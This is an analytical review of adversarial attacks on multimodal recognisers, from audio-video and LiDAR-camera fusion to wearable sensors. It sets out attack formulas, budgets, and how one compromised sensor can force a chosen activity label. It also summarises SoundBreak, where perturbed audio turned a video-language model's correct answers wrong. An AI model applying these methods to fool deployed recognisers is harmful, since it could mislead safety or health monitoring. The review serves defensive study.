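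The baseline cannot explain everything, because the fused model did not beat even the low baseline on EPIC-Kitchens. The size of the attack also matters. KITTI allows a fairly close comparison, since Yang, Lin and colleagues also attacked a detector on that dataset. Their detector combined a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and a depth map from a pair of cameras. When they attacked these streams one at a time, average precision for cars fell from 93.5% to 14.3%, 1.6% and 3.6%, respectively.

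They allowed a change of 16 levels out of 256. Wang and colleagues allowed a change of 2 when generating attacked camera images to train their detectors, and report that all their detectors did very badly under the largest changes they allowed in tests. In both sets of experiments, a strong enough attack on the camera defeated fusion. The results differ for weaker attacks, where the clean sensor still has some influence.

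The attacks also altered the data at different stages. Yang, Lin and colleagues changed the finished depth map pixel by pixel. Wang and colleagues moved the scanner's points in space and then recomputed the depth map, which smooths away part of the change. They also attacked AVOD, a fused detector that reads the LiDAR as a view from above, which preserved the point movements. Both of its sensors were very vulnerable, the LiDAR more so. They did not test a single-sensor version of AVOD, so their favourable conclusion about fusion rests on the detectors that use depth maps. Some of the robustness they observed may therefore come from the preprocessing rather than from fusion.

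A model can also look robust because it hardly uses the stream under attack. On KITTI, the early-fusion detector was extremely resistant to LiDAR attacks, but Wang and colleagues suspect that it made little use of the LiDAR. Its score on clean data was only slightly higher than the camera-only detector's (0.478 against 0.441). A detector that relies mostly on the camera is still vulnerable to attacks on the camera.

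### Does redundancy help?

If the streams of a fused model carry the same information, the clean ones should be able to replace an attacked one. The streams in EPIC-Kitchens overlap only in part. Frames are better for nouns and flow is better for verbs, so losing one lowers accuracy even without an attack. But dropping a stream and training on the other two lowers verb accuracy by only 3 to 9 points, whereas attacking it lowers accuracy by almost 59.

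KITTI is a stricter test because its streams are nearly interchangeable. Each stream alone detects cars with an average precision of at least 87%, and any two together reach at least 90%. The fused detector's performance still collapsed when one stream was corrupted. The clean streams contained enough information to detect the cars, but training only on clean data doesn't teach a model when to ignore one of its inputs.

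One experiment did find that clean inputs can outvote an attacked one, and it concerns activity recognition. Yang, Lin and colleagues took between two and five frames from each clip in UCF-101, a dataset of human actions, treated the frames as separate streams and attacked one of them. A model that classified each frame separately and averaged the outputs kept much of its accuracy:

| Frames per clip | Averaged outputs, clean | Averaged outputs, attacked | Early fusion, clean | Early fusion, attacked |
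|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.4 | 46.9 | 69.7 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 70.2 | 20.8 |
| 4 | 74.0 | 66.7 | 68.3 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 22.5 |

With five frames, the attack lowered the averaging model's accuracy by 6.5 points, whereas the model that averaged logits on EPIC-Kitchens lost almost all its accuracy. Weight can explain at most part of this difference. The attacked frame has a fifth of the weight and the attacked EPIC-Kitchens stream has a third, but the frame-averaging model also held up fairly well with three frames, when each frame has a third. With two frames, it still labelled 46.9% of clips correctly. The attack was evidently too weak on many clips to push one frame's output entirely onto a wrong action, because the other frame could never have outweighed that. It also matters whether the model averaged logits or probabilities, since only probabilities limit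 what one frame can contribute, but the experiment's description doesn't specify which outputs were averaged.

The table also shows early fusion doing much worse, whereas Wang and colleagues found their early-fusion detector sturdier. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments compared early fusion with different alternatives. Wang and colleagues compared it with joining features, while the UCF-101 experiment compared it with averaging outputs, which keeps the streams apart until the end. The experiments also combined their inputs differently. The UCF-101 model placed whole frames side by side in one large picture, while the detector stacked the sensors' readings for the same point in the scene, which may make a mismatch easier to detect.

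Adding clean streams gives a model some protection against attacks that are weak for that model, and more protection when the design limits each stream's share of the decision. The driving detectors and the UCF-101 frames are examples. None of these experiments supports the claim that accurate streams will protect a normally trained recogniser from a capable attacker, and the EPIC-Kitchens result is strong evidence against it.

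### What later work has changed

Tian and Xu (2021) reached a similar view in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, which tested several fusion and attack methods on event recognition from sound and video. They found that adding a second stream does not always make a model more robust, and can lower its performance when the inputs are unreliable. They attribute this to the models' tendency to use both streams as fully as possible. People can recognise an event by sight or hearing alone, but a fused network does not learn to rely on a single stream unless it is trained to do so.

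Later studies have qualified the finding that attacking any single stream is enough. In the experiments described earlier by Yang, Wei and colleagues on Kinetics-Sounds, a dataset of human actions, attacking the sound severely degraded a standard model's performance, while attacking the video hardly affected it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives*, trained a different network on the same dataset and found that it relied more on video. When they blanked out up to 30% of the time steps in one stream and then in the other, performance fell 12.3 points more without the video than without the sound.

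The comparison is loose because blanking out data is not an attack, but it suggests that which stream is weak depends on the trained network, not on the activities or the sensors. If so, operators could not look up which stream to guard and would have to attack each stream of their own model to find out.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues rate models that join features as relatively robust compared with models that add them. But when they computed a one-step attack on seven models together and used it on an eighth, it still fooled the feature-joining models 79.9% of the time on average. They changed both sound and video, so the result shows that joining features is a weak defence by itself, but not whether a clean stream would have helped.

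The most striking recent single-stream result comes from question answering rather than activity recognition. *SoundBreak* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attacked only a video's sound, leaving the picture and the question unchanged. Its main target was VideoLLaMA2, a language model that also takes in video and audio. The researchers trained one perturbation in advance and added it to every clip's sound. On a multiple-choice test, it turned 96% of the model's correct answers into wrong ones and cut accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%. As on EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy fell below chance, so the altered sound did more than deprive the model of information.

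However, the perturbation carried about four times the energy of the original sound, by the signal-to-noise ratio that Hussain and colleagues report. They emphasise that some of their other attacks score well on a measure of perceptual distortion. Among the attacks whose perturbation was no stronger than the original sound, the most successful changed 56% of the correct answers. The 96% attack also worked poorly on unfamiliar material, changing only 14% of the correct answers about videos of musical performances. The clean picture therefore did not protect the model from a perturbation fitted to that kind of sound, but most correct answers stayed the same when the perturbation was fitted to other sounds.

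Recent work on EPIC-Kitchens deals with missing streams, not attacked ones. In *Multimodal Knowledge Distillation for Egocentric Action Recognition Robust to Missing Modalities*, Santos-Villafranca, Carrión-Ojeda and colleagues (2025) note that most recognisers with several streams assume all of them will be present, and lose much of their accuracy or fail altogether when one is missing. In the attack experiments, the models that achieved 50.0% to 55.8% accuracy with two clean streams had been trained on exactly those two. An operator who discovers an attack and switches off the corrupted stream therefore cannot count on the same accuracy from a model trained on three.

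## What can an attacker do with one compromised wearable device?

Most of the evidence on attacks against wearables comes from Ade Kurniawan and two groups of co-authors, who used the MHealth dataset. On this dataset, an attacker who knows the classifier and controls one device, or even one sensor inside it, can usually choose which activity the system reports. It is far less clear how much the attacker must alter the sensor data.

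### Changing every channel

Earlier work gave the attacker control of all the data. In *Adar*, Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2019) attacked two recognisers trained on accelerometer and gyroscope recordings of 30 people doing six activities. The attacker had full knowledge of the model. One recogniser was a deep network that took as input 561 statistics computed from each 2.56-second window. The other was a convolutional network, which passes small learned filters along the raw signal.

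The attacks cut the first network's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4% and the second's from 93.1% to 16.8%. Guessing among six equally common activities would be right 16.7% of the time, so the second network did no better than guessing and the first did much worse. These figures don't show which network is more robust, because a budget for computed statistics and a budget for raw readings allow different changes. Sah's own account of the work nevertheless suggests that the convolutional network is. When the researchers also trained the first network on attacked examples, its accuracy rose by 49.1% on such examples in the worst case but fell by 13.2% on clean data.

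*Adar* tests two ways of making windows of other activities register as sitting, one using a single full-size step and the other using many small steps. The small steps were better at producing the chosen label. On raw signals, the single step succeeded less often with a large budget than with a small one, because a change of that size distorts the window without moving it towards sitting. A larger budget makes errors easier to cause, but an attacker who wants a particular label also has to get the shape of the change right.

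None of this tests fusion. With every channel under attack, no clean stream is left to contradict the altered ones.

### Reading and altering only the ankle

Kurniawan and colleagues took away most of that control in their 2022 experiments. Their attacker has broken into the ankle device and can read and change its 9 channels, but he can't read or change the 14 channels from the chest and wrist. He still knows the network fully.

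Because the network mixes its streams early, the best change to an ankle reading depends on chest and wrist readings that he can't see. The researchers get round this by having him do the work in advance, in four steps:

1. The attacker trains an estimator, a network that takes ankle readings and guesses the chest and wrist readings that go with them. For this he needs recordings of all three devices from other people.
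2. He records the victim's ankle readings for a while and runs them through the estimator. The result is a set of complete windows, x̂, in which the ankle part is real and the rest is guesswork.
3. He trains a second network, the generator G, to turn ankle readings into a perturbation that makes the recogniser choose his target class t.
4. He installs the generator and lets it alter the ankle readings as they come in.

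The estimator trains against a third network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the estimator's output from real recordings. The two train in turn until the estimates pass as real. This rewards readings that are plausible alongside the ankle data, even if they differ from the true readings at that moment.

In the third step, the generator's weights change so as to lower

average over windows of L(x̂ + M ⊙ G(ankle readings), t)

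where L is the recogniser's loss for the target class and M is the mask that confines the change to the ankle channels. In the last step the recogniser receives

x′ = x + M ⊙ G(ankle readings so far)

in which x now contains the real chest and wrist readings. If the guesses were good, a perturbation that worked on x̂ should also work on x.

The victims were the two volunteers whose data was left out of the recogniser's training. The generator was trained on the victims' own ankle recordings, which is realistic for an attacker who has been eavesdropping. But the paper doesn't mention setting any of those recordings aside for the test, so the success rates may have been measured on the same movements used to train the generator.

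### How much the guesses matter

To find out how well the attack could work at best, Kurniawan and colleagues first skipped the estimator and trained the generator on the victims' real readings from all three devices. During the attack, the generator still received only the ankle readings. Every attempt to pass off arm raises as knee bends succeeded. Attempts to pass off jogging as running did poorly, which is odd because the two movements are so similar, and the paper doesn't explain it. Even for the hardest pair of activities, more than half the attempts succeeded.

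They then used the estimator, trained first on five people and then on only three. Its average squared error over the 12 activities rose from 22.3 to 30.1. The increase was small for walking (21.8 to 25.4) and large for running (20.0 to 35.6). The attack's success rate fell as the error rose.

The drop was uneven across target activities, though. With the three-person estimator, the attacker could still usually get arm raises classified as walking, but most attempts to get them classified as jogging or jumping failed. All these attacks start from the same arm-raising windows and use the same guesses about the chest and wrist, so the quality of the guesses can't explain the difference by itself, and some targets must depend on the guesses more than others.

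### Two routes to the wrong label

Kurniawan and colleagues looked for the reason with integrated gradients, a method that divides a model's output among its input features. It starts from a baseline input b, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradient along the way. For feature i and class j, with output fⱼ, the score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂fⱼ(b + a(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ da

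A large positive score means the feature pushed the output towards class j, and a negative score means it pushed the output away. The scores add up to the model's output for x minus its output for b.

On clean data, the classifier relies on more than one device for every class. For instance, "standing" depends heavily on one magnetometer axis at the ankle, and on one accelerometer axis and two magnetometer axes at the wrist. In an attacked window, the most important features are very different from those in real data of the target activity, because the generator is trained only to lower the loss, not to imitate real walking.

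In some successful attacks, the ankle features contribute so much to the target class that they outweigh the chest and wrist features. One example is the attack that uses the three-person estimator to get arm raises relabelled as walking. Bad guesses about the chest and wrist readings do little harm to these attacks, because the attacker knows the ankle readings and the network exactly and can calculate the ankle features' contributions.

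In other attacks, the untouched devices contribute strongly to the wrong label. The altered ankle readings move the combined input to a region where the real chest and wrist readings count as evidence for the target class. Such an attack works only if the attacker knows roughly what the chest and wrist readings are.

A small example shows why the second route is fragile. Let the target's lead over the true class be A + k · w, where A is the ankle sensor's direct contribution, w is a wrist reading, and k is the weight the network gives to that reading. In a nonlinear network, k can depend on the ankle reading. Suppose that in clean data A = −3, k = −2 and w = 2, so the lead is −7 and the label is correct.

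On the first route, swamping, the attacker raises A to 10 and leaves k alone. The lead becomes 10 − 4 = 6, and the attack succeeds for any w below 5. On the second route, the attacker raises A only to −2 but changes k to 1.5, so the lead becomes −2 + 3 = 1. If the attacker guessed that w was 2 and it is really 1, the lead is −0.5 and the attack fails, while the first route would still have worked. A network that mixes its streams early allows both routes, but k is fixed in the additive fusion models described earlier, so only swamping is possible there.

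The evidence for the two routes is only suggestive, because it consists of averaged scores for a few attacks that all start from arm raises. A more direct test would replace the chest and wrist readings in an attacked window with readings from another moment. If the ankle readings are overriding the others, the wrong label should stay.

Kurniawan and colleagues also note that they attacked only one model on one dataset, and that the attacker had an accurate copy of that model, which could become outdated if the operator updated the original. They expect the attack to be harder if the victim moves very differently from the people whose data trained the estimator.

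### Attacks from the wrist and chest

A follow-up from the same project, *Detection of Sensors Used for Adversarial Examples against Machine Learning Models* (2023), ran the generator attack from each of the three devices. Many activities were highly vulnerable to attacks from every device, although some attacks remained difficult. Most surprisingly, an attacker can do a lot even with the chest device, which supplies only 5 of the 23 channels and recognises activities worst when used alone.

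This study's generator was trained on data from the other eight volunteers, without the victims' recordings, which removes one doubt about the earlier study. But its criterion for success is weaker. The recogniser gives each activity a separate score between 0 and 1, and an attack counts as successful if the target activity's score exceeds 0.60, even if the true activity's score does too. Some of these successes may therefore have added a false label without removing the correct one.

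The study cites two earlier demonstrations as evidence that an attacker can compromise a device. In one, researchers altered sensor data by compromising the device's software. In the other, they modified the hardware, which requires physical access.

### One sensor at a time

An attacker might control only one of a device's several sensors. Kurniawan and three new co-authors tested this case in *A Hybrid Optimization Framework for Sensor-Specific Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, the December 2025 preprint mentioned earlier, which has not been peer reviewed. Their attacker can alter only a single sensor group of two or three channels, which is less than in the 2022 study. However, the attacker has access to more information than in 2022, reading all 23 channels and computing a new perturbation for every window with full knowledge of the network.

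The attack begins with projected gradient descent, modified so that each step keeps part of the previous direction:

g ← 0.9 · g + ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁

δ ← clip(δ − 0.025 · sign(g), −0.6, 0.6) ⊙ M

Here ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. The momentum term 0.9 · g steadies the search when the gradient keeps changing direction. The attack runs for up to 100 steps from each of three random starting points and stops early once the target label appears in two successive checks. If this attack fails, the attacker then runs a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack.

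For each of the 96 combinations of 8 sensor groups and 12 target activities, the researchers attacked up to 50 windows that the network had labelled correctly. The combined attack produced the chosen label 96.46% of the time, compared with 89.15% for the modified gradient descent alone and 51.27% for a standard Carlini-Wagner attack. The last column of the table gives the number of failures, calculated from the success rates by assuming that each sensor group had its full 600 attempts.

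| Sensor altered | Success rate (%) | Failures in 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Ankle accelerometer | 99.83 | 1 |
| Wrist accelerometer | 99.50 | 3 |
| Chest accelerometer | 97.83 | 13 |
| The two gyroscopes | 99.00 and 96.67 | 6 and 20 |
| Ankle magnetometer | 95.50 | 27 |
| Electrocardiogram (chest) | 92.33 | 46 |
| Wrist magnetometer | 91.00 | 54 |

Changing only the electrocardiogram forced the attacker's chosen activity in more than nine attempts out of ten, although a heart signal presumably reveals little about whether someone is sitting or bending their knees. A sensor stream can evidently control the decision even when it contributes little to accuracy on clean data. In *STAR-RL*, another preprint without peer review, Kurniawan (2026) altered all the sensors on the same dataset, and the success rate was no higher, at 95.20%.

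Success also depends on the target activity. Every attempt succeeded when the target was climbing stairs, knee bends or jumping. Sitting, lying down and walking were the hardest targets, with success rates of 87% to 92%, and for sitting and lying down the rate varied from 66% to 100% depending on the sensor. According to the preprint, this is because a network recognises rest by the absence of movement, which is harder to fake than a distinctive motion. That may be right for sitting and lying down, but it doesn't explain walking. The results also don't support the abstract's statement that high-motion activities are vulnerable without exception, since jogging and running are not among the three targets with a 100% success rate.

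The choice of sensor could therefore decide whether an attacker can disguise an emergency as rest. But the MHealth dataset contains no falls, so nobody has tested that case on it.

### What the sensor ranking is worth

*A Hybrid Optimization Framework* ranks accelerometers as the most vulnerable sensors, followed by gyroscopes, magnetometers and the electrocardiogram. Its table only roughly supports this ranking, because one gyroscope is more vulnerable than the chest accelerometer, and the electrocardiogram is more vulnerable than the wrist magnetometer. The preprint's introduction also contradicts the ranking, stating that heart sensors are more vulnerable than multi-axis motion sensors.

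Small differences between sensors mean nothing here, because all the windows come from two people and overlap heavily. The ankle and wrist accelerometers, for example, differ by two windows out of 600. The preprint uses McNemar's test, which compares two methods on the same cases, to show that the first and last sensors in the table differ. It reports a statistic of 87.43, but with 1 and 54 failures in 600 attempts, the statistic can't exceed 53. Even 53 would be significant if the windows were independent, which they aren't.

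The preprint explains the order by how much each sensor reveals about movement, and it attributes the electrocardiogram's low position to weak correlation between its two channels. A simpler possible explanation for that low position is that the attacker can change only 1,000 numbers in each window of the electrocardiogram, compared with 1,500 for the other sensors.

Scaling could also affect the ranking. If a few extreme spikes set a channel's range in the training data, ordinary readings occupy a narrow band after normalisation, and a budget of 0.6 is huge compared with that band. The same budget is less extreme in a channel without spikes. Giving each sensor a budget proportional to its normal variation would separate the sensor's importance from this effect.

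### How large are the changes?

Neither line of work shows that a small change is enough. The 2022 paper defines its attack without limiting the size of the change. The only relevant number is an epsilon of 0.3, listed in the generator's training settings next to the learning rate for the Adam optimiser. Adam has its own constant called epsilon, so it isn't clear that the 0.3 is a limit on the size of the change.

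If it is one, its unit is unknown, but is unlikely to be a fraction of each channel's range. If the data were scaled from 0 to 1 and the guesses stayed within that range, the squared error over all 23 channels could be at most 23, but the three-person estimator's error is above 25 for every activity.

The 2025 preprint calls its changes stealthy because their average size is only 1.7% of the range of the data, but this percentage doesn't measure how visible the changes are. It comes from dividing 23.1, a norm, by 1359.75, the range for single readings. The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the readings in a window, so it grows with the length of the window. If every reading changes by 0.1, the norm is 3.9 for 1,500 readings and 5.5 for 3,000.

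The comparable figure is the typical change to a single reading, the norm divided by the square root of the number of readings. For a sensor with three channels, that is 23.1 / √1500, or 0.60. According to the preprint, every channel was scaled to run from 0 to 1, so a typical reading would have moved by 60% of the channel's range, which is too much to be stealthy if someone compared the signal with the original.

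The reported norms also conflict with the stated budget. With ε = 0.6, a perturbation's norm can be at most 0.6 · √1500 = 23.2 for a three-channel sensor and 19.0 for the electrocardiogram, but the preprint reports an average of 24.7 for projected gradient descent. The actual maximum is even lower because the attack keeps altered readings between 0 and 1, so a reading of 0.5, for example, can't move by 0.6.

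Data scaled from 0 to 1 can't have a span of 1359.75, so perhaps the attack ran on unscaled readings. An ε of 0.6 would then mean 0.6 metres per second squared for an accelerometer, or about half a percent of the sensor's range of 12 g, and the changes would be small. Using unscaled readings would also explain how the average norm could come so close to the limit. But that explanation contradicts the preprint's description of its method, and the 24.7 would still be impossible. The true size of the changes could therefore be anything from under 1% of the range to more than half of it.

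The preprint also argues that the changes are hard to detect because of their frequency. They are mostly below 5 Hz, like human movement, and for rhythmic activities they follow the rhythm. A filter that removes high-frequency noise would therefore leave them in place. The preprint also claims that the signals are plausible as human movement, but their low frequency doesn't show this, because a slow change can still be far too large for a person to produce.

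### Which findings hold up

The preprint has problems beyond the budget. It gives the network's accuracy on clean data as 94.3% in one place and 98.22% in another. The parts of the network add up to about 560,000 parameters, less than half of the stated 1.2 million. The set-up describes one ordinary memory layer, but the limitations mention a bidirectional one, which reads the window in both directions. Perhaps the researchers used two networks and mixed up their details. Others may not be able to check this, because the preprint says in one passage that the complete code is public and in another that only vetted researchers receive the attack code.

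The success rates look more reliable. All eight convert to whole numbers of windows out of 600, and together they make 4,630 successes in 4,800 attempts, or 96.46%. The results reported separately for the two stages agree with this. Gradient descent succeeded in 87.3% of cases and the second attack in 72.4% of the remainder, for a total of 96.5%. This agreement makes a simple reporting error in the headline result unlikely, though it doesn't prove that the experiment was sound.

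An attacker with full knowledge of the model can usually force a chosen label through one sensor, and this appears to hold for every kind of sensor in the dataset. This central finding also fits the 2022 experiments and the attacks on kitchen videos. The evidence that accelerometers are easier to exploit than the wrist magnetometer or the electrocardiogram is weaker, but the claim may well be true of this network.

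The stated budget is so large that almost any change might fool the network, and the preprint doesn't include random noise of the same size as a control. Its transfer tests, which applied perturbations made for one sensor to another, partly address this concern. The perturbations produced the target label in 28% to 42% of cases between sensors of the same kind, such as two accelerometers, but in only about 3% between different kinds. The exact shape of the change evidently matters, as it did in *Adar*.

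*A Hybrid Optimization Framework* treats the low transfer rates as an advantage for defenders and recommends more redundant sensors. Low transfer may help with consistency checks between sensors, but it doesn't make the network harder to attack. An attacker who breaks into a different sensor can compute a new perturbation instead of reusing an old one, and the table above shows how often that works.

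The experiment used a separate perturbation for every window, but in a live attack a compromised sensor can send each reading only once. Because the windows overlap, each reading appears in ten of them, and neighbouring windows may require different changes to it. Computing the perturbations is also too slow for a live attack, at an average of 2.4 seconds per window on a powerful graphics card. The 96.46% applies to windows attacked one by one, and a continuous attack from the device would probably do worse. The 2022 generator avoids both problems by producing a single change for each reading as it arrives, but its success rates are lower for some activities and depend on how well the attacker can guess the rest of the body's movements.

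## What changes when several streams are perturbed together?

An attacker who controls several streams can usually force a wrong label with smaller changes to each one, and can also defeat fusion rules that withstand the loss of any single stream. But the attacker has to break into more of the system, coordinate the changes and avoid detection in more places.

### A budget for each stream

A joint attack treats the changes to all k streams as one problem. In the untargeted case, the attacker tries to

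maximise L(f(x₁ + δ₁, …, xₖ + δₖ), y), with ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ εᵢ for every stream i

A targeted attack minimises the loss for the target class. A single-stream attack is the special case in which every budget except one is zero. The only adjustment to projected gradient descent is to clip each stream's perturbation to its own budget after every step. This adds little computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all the streams.

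Computing the perturbations together also keeps them from pushing the classifier toward different wrong labels. Suppose that for a window of walking data, the walking logit is 9 higher than the logits for sitting and cycling. If the ankle perturbation raises sitting by 5 and the wrist perturbation raises cycling by 5, walking still leads both by 4. If both perturbations raise sitting by 5, for a total of 10, the predicted label changes to sitting.

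The perturbation budgets have to differ because the streams have different units. A single ε of 0.5 would allow a jolt of 0.5 g in an accelerometer reading, which is half the pull of gravity. It would also allow a change of 0.5 millivolts in a heart signal, which would badly distort it, since that is around half the height of the main spike in a typical heartbeat. But it would limit the change in a gyroscope reading to 0.5 degrees per second, which is trivial next to the swing of a walking leg.

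Normalisation removes the units but doesn't make the budgets equivalent. If a channel has a range of 20 units and a standard deviation of 2, an ε of 0.6 allows a change of 12 units when the system scales by range. When it divides by the standard deviation, an ε of 0.8 allows only 1.6 units. The scale also comes from all the activities together, so a change of one standard deviation might go unnoticed in a window of running but be obvious in a window of sitting. A budget proportional to a sensor's normal variation, as suggested earlier, should therefore depend on the activity too.

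### Dividing the budget

In the three-stream example used earlier, the streams contribute 4, 3 and 2 logits to a fused margin of 9. Suppose now that a change of size ε moves those contributions by up to 30ε, 20ε and 10ε. For an additive model, the attack succeeds once

30ε₁ + 20ε₂ + 10ε₃ > 9

Attacking the first stream alone takes an ε of 0.30, and attacking all three equally takes 0.15. A filter that catches any change above 0.2 would stop the single-stream attack but miss the joint one.

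Equal changes are best if the attacker wants the largest change to be as small as possible. He may care more about total energy, the sum of the squared changes. The energy of a small extra change to a stream grows in proportion to how much he has already changed it, so he should keep moving effort between streams until each gives the same return. That happens when the changes are proportional to the sensitivities:

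εᵢ = 9 · sᵢ / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

If the streams have sensitivities of 30, 20 and 10 and contain the same number of readings, the changes are about 0.19, 0.13 and 0.06. The total energy is 0.058, compared with 0.068 for the equal division and 0.090 for the attack on the first stream alone.

The joint attack is larger by a third measure, the sum of the changes. Three changes of 0.15 add up to 0.45, more than the 0.30 required to attack the first stream alone. Whether spreading an attack across streams makes it smaller therefore depends on which measure the defender uses.

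Changing the budgets can also change which stream is best to attack. If the operator would tolerate changes four times as large in the third stream, its effective sensitivity rises from 10 to 40 and it becomes the best of the three to attack. A ranking of sensors by vulnerability is therefore of little use without the budgets used to compute it.

### A second corrupted stream

Averaging probabilities protected the example against one corrupted stream. When the attacker drove the first stream's probability for the true class to zero, the average was still 0.61. If the attacker does the same to the second stream, the average falls to 0.29 and the predicted label changes.

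With the first stream at zero, the attacker only has to lower the second stream's margin from 3 to about 0.5. The second stream still favours the true class, but too weakly to outweigh the first.

The table gives the smallest equal change that flips the decision under each of three fusion rules, using the same margins and sensitivities and only two classes.

| Streams attacked | Averaged logits | Averaged probabilities | Majority vote |
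|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.30 | Impossible | Impossible |
| First and second | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two rules that limit each stream's influence work better against one corrupted stream but slightly worse against two. A majority vote is the easiest to flip when two streams are corrupted, because it ignores how confident the remaining stream is. Defences designed for an attacker who controls one stream, the case that Yang, Lin and colleagues study, may also not protect against an attacker who controls two.

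### Sound and picture under attack together

In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu compared attacks on one stream with attacks on both. Their recogniser takes six seconds of sound and one video frame from the middle of that period. Separate networks turn the sound and the frame into 512 features each, and a single linear layer classifies the joined features, so the model is additive in the sense used above.

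The experiments used three datasets: MIT-MUSIC (104 test clips of 11 instruments), Kinetics-Sounds (3,103 test clips of 27 human actions) and AVE (402 test clips of 28 kinds of event). The attacker had full knowledge of the model and counted any wrong label as a success. The table gives accuracy in percent with a perturbation budget of 0.06 for each attacked stream. The ten-step attack uses momentum.

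| Dataset and attack | No attack | Sound | Picture | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC, one step | 88.5 | 51.9 | 45.2 | 15.4 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, one step | 72.4 | 36.4 | 26.4 | 8.1 |
| AVE, one step | 70.4 | 40.6 | 24.9 | 8.7 |
| MIT-MUSIC, ten steps | 88.5 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds, ten steps | 72.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 0.3 |
| AVE, ten steps | 70.4 | 15.2 | 10.2 | 0.3 |

The joint attack always did the most damage, as expected, since it could alter twice as many inputs. The one-step results are more informative because they leave room for the attacks to differ. On Kinetics-Sounds, about half of the correctly recognised clips survived the attack on the sound and 36% survived the attack on the picture. If the two attacks had acted independently, about 18% would have survived both, giving an accuracy of 13%, but the actual accuracy was 8.1%. The other two datasets show the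 same pattern, with an accuracy of 15.4% instead of an expected 27% on MIT-MUSIC and 8.7% instead of 14% on AVE. An additive model can produce this result, because a clip with enough margin to withstand either change may not have enough to withstand both.

In another comparison, Tian and Xu gave the single-stream attacks a budget of 0.12, twice the 0.06 per stream they gave the joint attack, but the joint attack still did more damage. On Kinetics-Sounds, a one-step attack on the visual stream alone reduced accuracy to 15.1%, while a one-step attack on both streams reduced it to 8.2%.

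The simple formula does not predict this, because if a stream's effect grows in proportion to ε, doubling the change to the more sensitive stream should do at least as well as dividing the budget across streams. But doubling the sound budget lowered accuracy only from 36.4% to 33.4%. One large step follows a gradient that is accurate only near the starting point, so the later part of the step is largely wasted. The more sensitive stream may also differ from clip to clip, in which case an attacker restricted to one stream will often have the less sensitive one. With the ten-step attack, doubling the sound budget helped more, cutting accuracy from 11.2% to 3.9%, but the joint attack cut it to 0.3%.

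A fused model also gives a joint attacker more inputs to alter than a single-stream model does. Under the ten-step attack, a picture-only model's accuracy fell to 5.8% on Kinetics-Sounds and 5.2% on AVE, while the fused model's fell to 0.3% on each. Across both attacks and all three datasets, the fused model was more accurate only once, by four clips on MIT-MUSIC. Adding sound improved recognition of clean clips but made the model easier to fool when an attacker could alter both streams.

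The figures show that attacking both streams together is much more effective on these models than attacking one alone. They are weaker evidence that images are inherently easier to attack than sound, because Tian and Xu, like Yang, Wei and colleagues, gave both streams the same numerical perturbation budget.

### Does mixing the streams make a joint attack easier?

Tian and Xu also tried five ways of fusing the sound and picture features on MIT-MUSIC. Under the one-step joint attack, accuracy was 15.4% when the features were joined and 3.9% when they were added. Gated versions of these two methods, in which one stream's features scale the other's, had accuracies of 13.5% and 4.8% respectively. A fifth method, which uses the sound to rescale and shift the picture features, had 3.9%. Tian and Xu suggest that more interaction between the streams may make a model more vulnerable to joint attacks.

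The mathematics does not support that explanation well. If a linear layer W reads the sum of the two feature vectors, the result is

W(f₁ + f₂) = Wf₁ + Wf₂

Adding the features is the same as joining them, except that both streams have to share one set of weights. Neither method lets one stream alter the effect of the other. Gates do, but including them with joined features resulted in only two fewer correct clips out of 104. The difference between keeping the features separate and adding them is larger, so the shared weights are a more likely cause. However, the test set is small and each model was trained only once, so these results can't establish the cause.

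Attention does create a direct link between streams. In a further experiment, Tian and Xu trained a model to find the source of a sound in an image. The model uses the sound's features to decide which positions in the image get the most attention. In their examples, an attack on the sound alone could draw the model's attention away from the true source. They don't report an error rate, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

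### An attack that drives the streams apart

Most of these attacks treat a multi-stream input as one long list of numbers. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2025) designed one that uses the relationship between the streams. It adds two terms to the usual attack on the classifier's loss.

One term rewards perturbations that produce steady features over time, so that the attack doesn't depend on details of particular moments. The other penalises the cosine similarity between the sound's features and the picture's:

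(f₁ · f₂) / (‖f₁‖ · ‖f₂‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The attacker lowers it to make the network's internal features for the sound and the picture less alike, while keeping each perturbation within its own budget.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues computed perturbations on one model and tested them on that model and seven others. On Kinetics-Sounds, the full attack caused errors on an average of 95.2% of clips across the eight models. Used alone, the attack's term for steady features beat the strongest earlier method they tested by 15.7 points.

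The evidence for the misalignment term is less direct. Among four standard attacks, those that transferred better to other models also left the sound and picture features less similar. But stronger attacks generally move features further, so the lower similarity could be a side effect of strength. The baselines may also have been weaker than necessary. The many-step version of the fast gradient sign method sometimes did worse than a single step even when the attacker knew the model, which suggests that its settings were poor. Since every attack in the comparison altered both streams, the 95.2% doesn't measure how much altering the second stream added.

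### STAR-RL: a learned attack on all the sensors

The only joint attack on MHealth described so far is STAR-RL, from Kurniawan's unreviewed preprint of January 2026. The attacker knows the network fully and can alter all 23 channels. For each ten-second window, the attack works as follows:

1. It looks up the target class for the window's true activity. This is the wrong class to which the network already gives the highest average probability on windows of that activity.
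2. A controller, a small neural network, looks at the true activity, the network's current confidence in the true and target classes, the size of the perturbation and the recent progress.
3. The controller picks one of four methods and sets its budget and step size. Two are versions of projected gradient descent, one is the momentum method and one is a Carlini-Wagner attack that gives priority to success over small size.
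4. A mask multiplies the changes to gyroscopes and magnetometers by 1.5 and those to accelerometers and the electrocardiogram by 0.5.
5. If the network doesn't yet return the target class, the controller chooses again.

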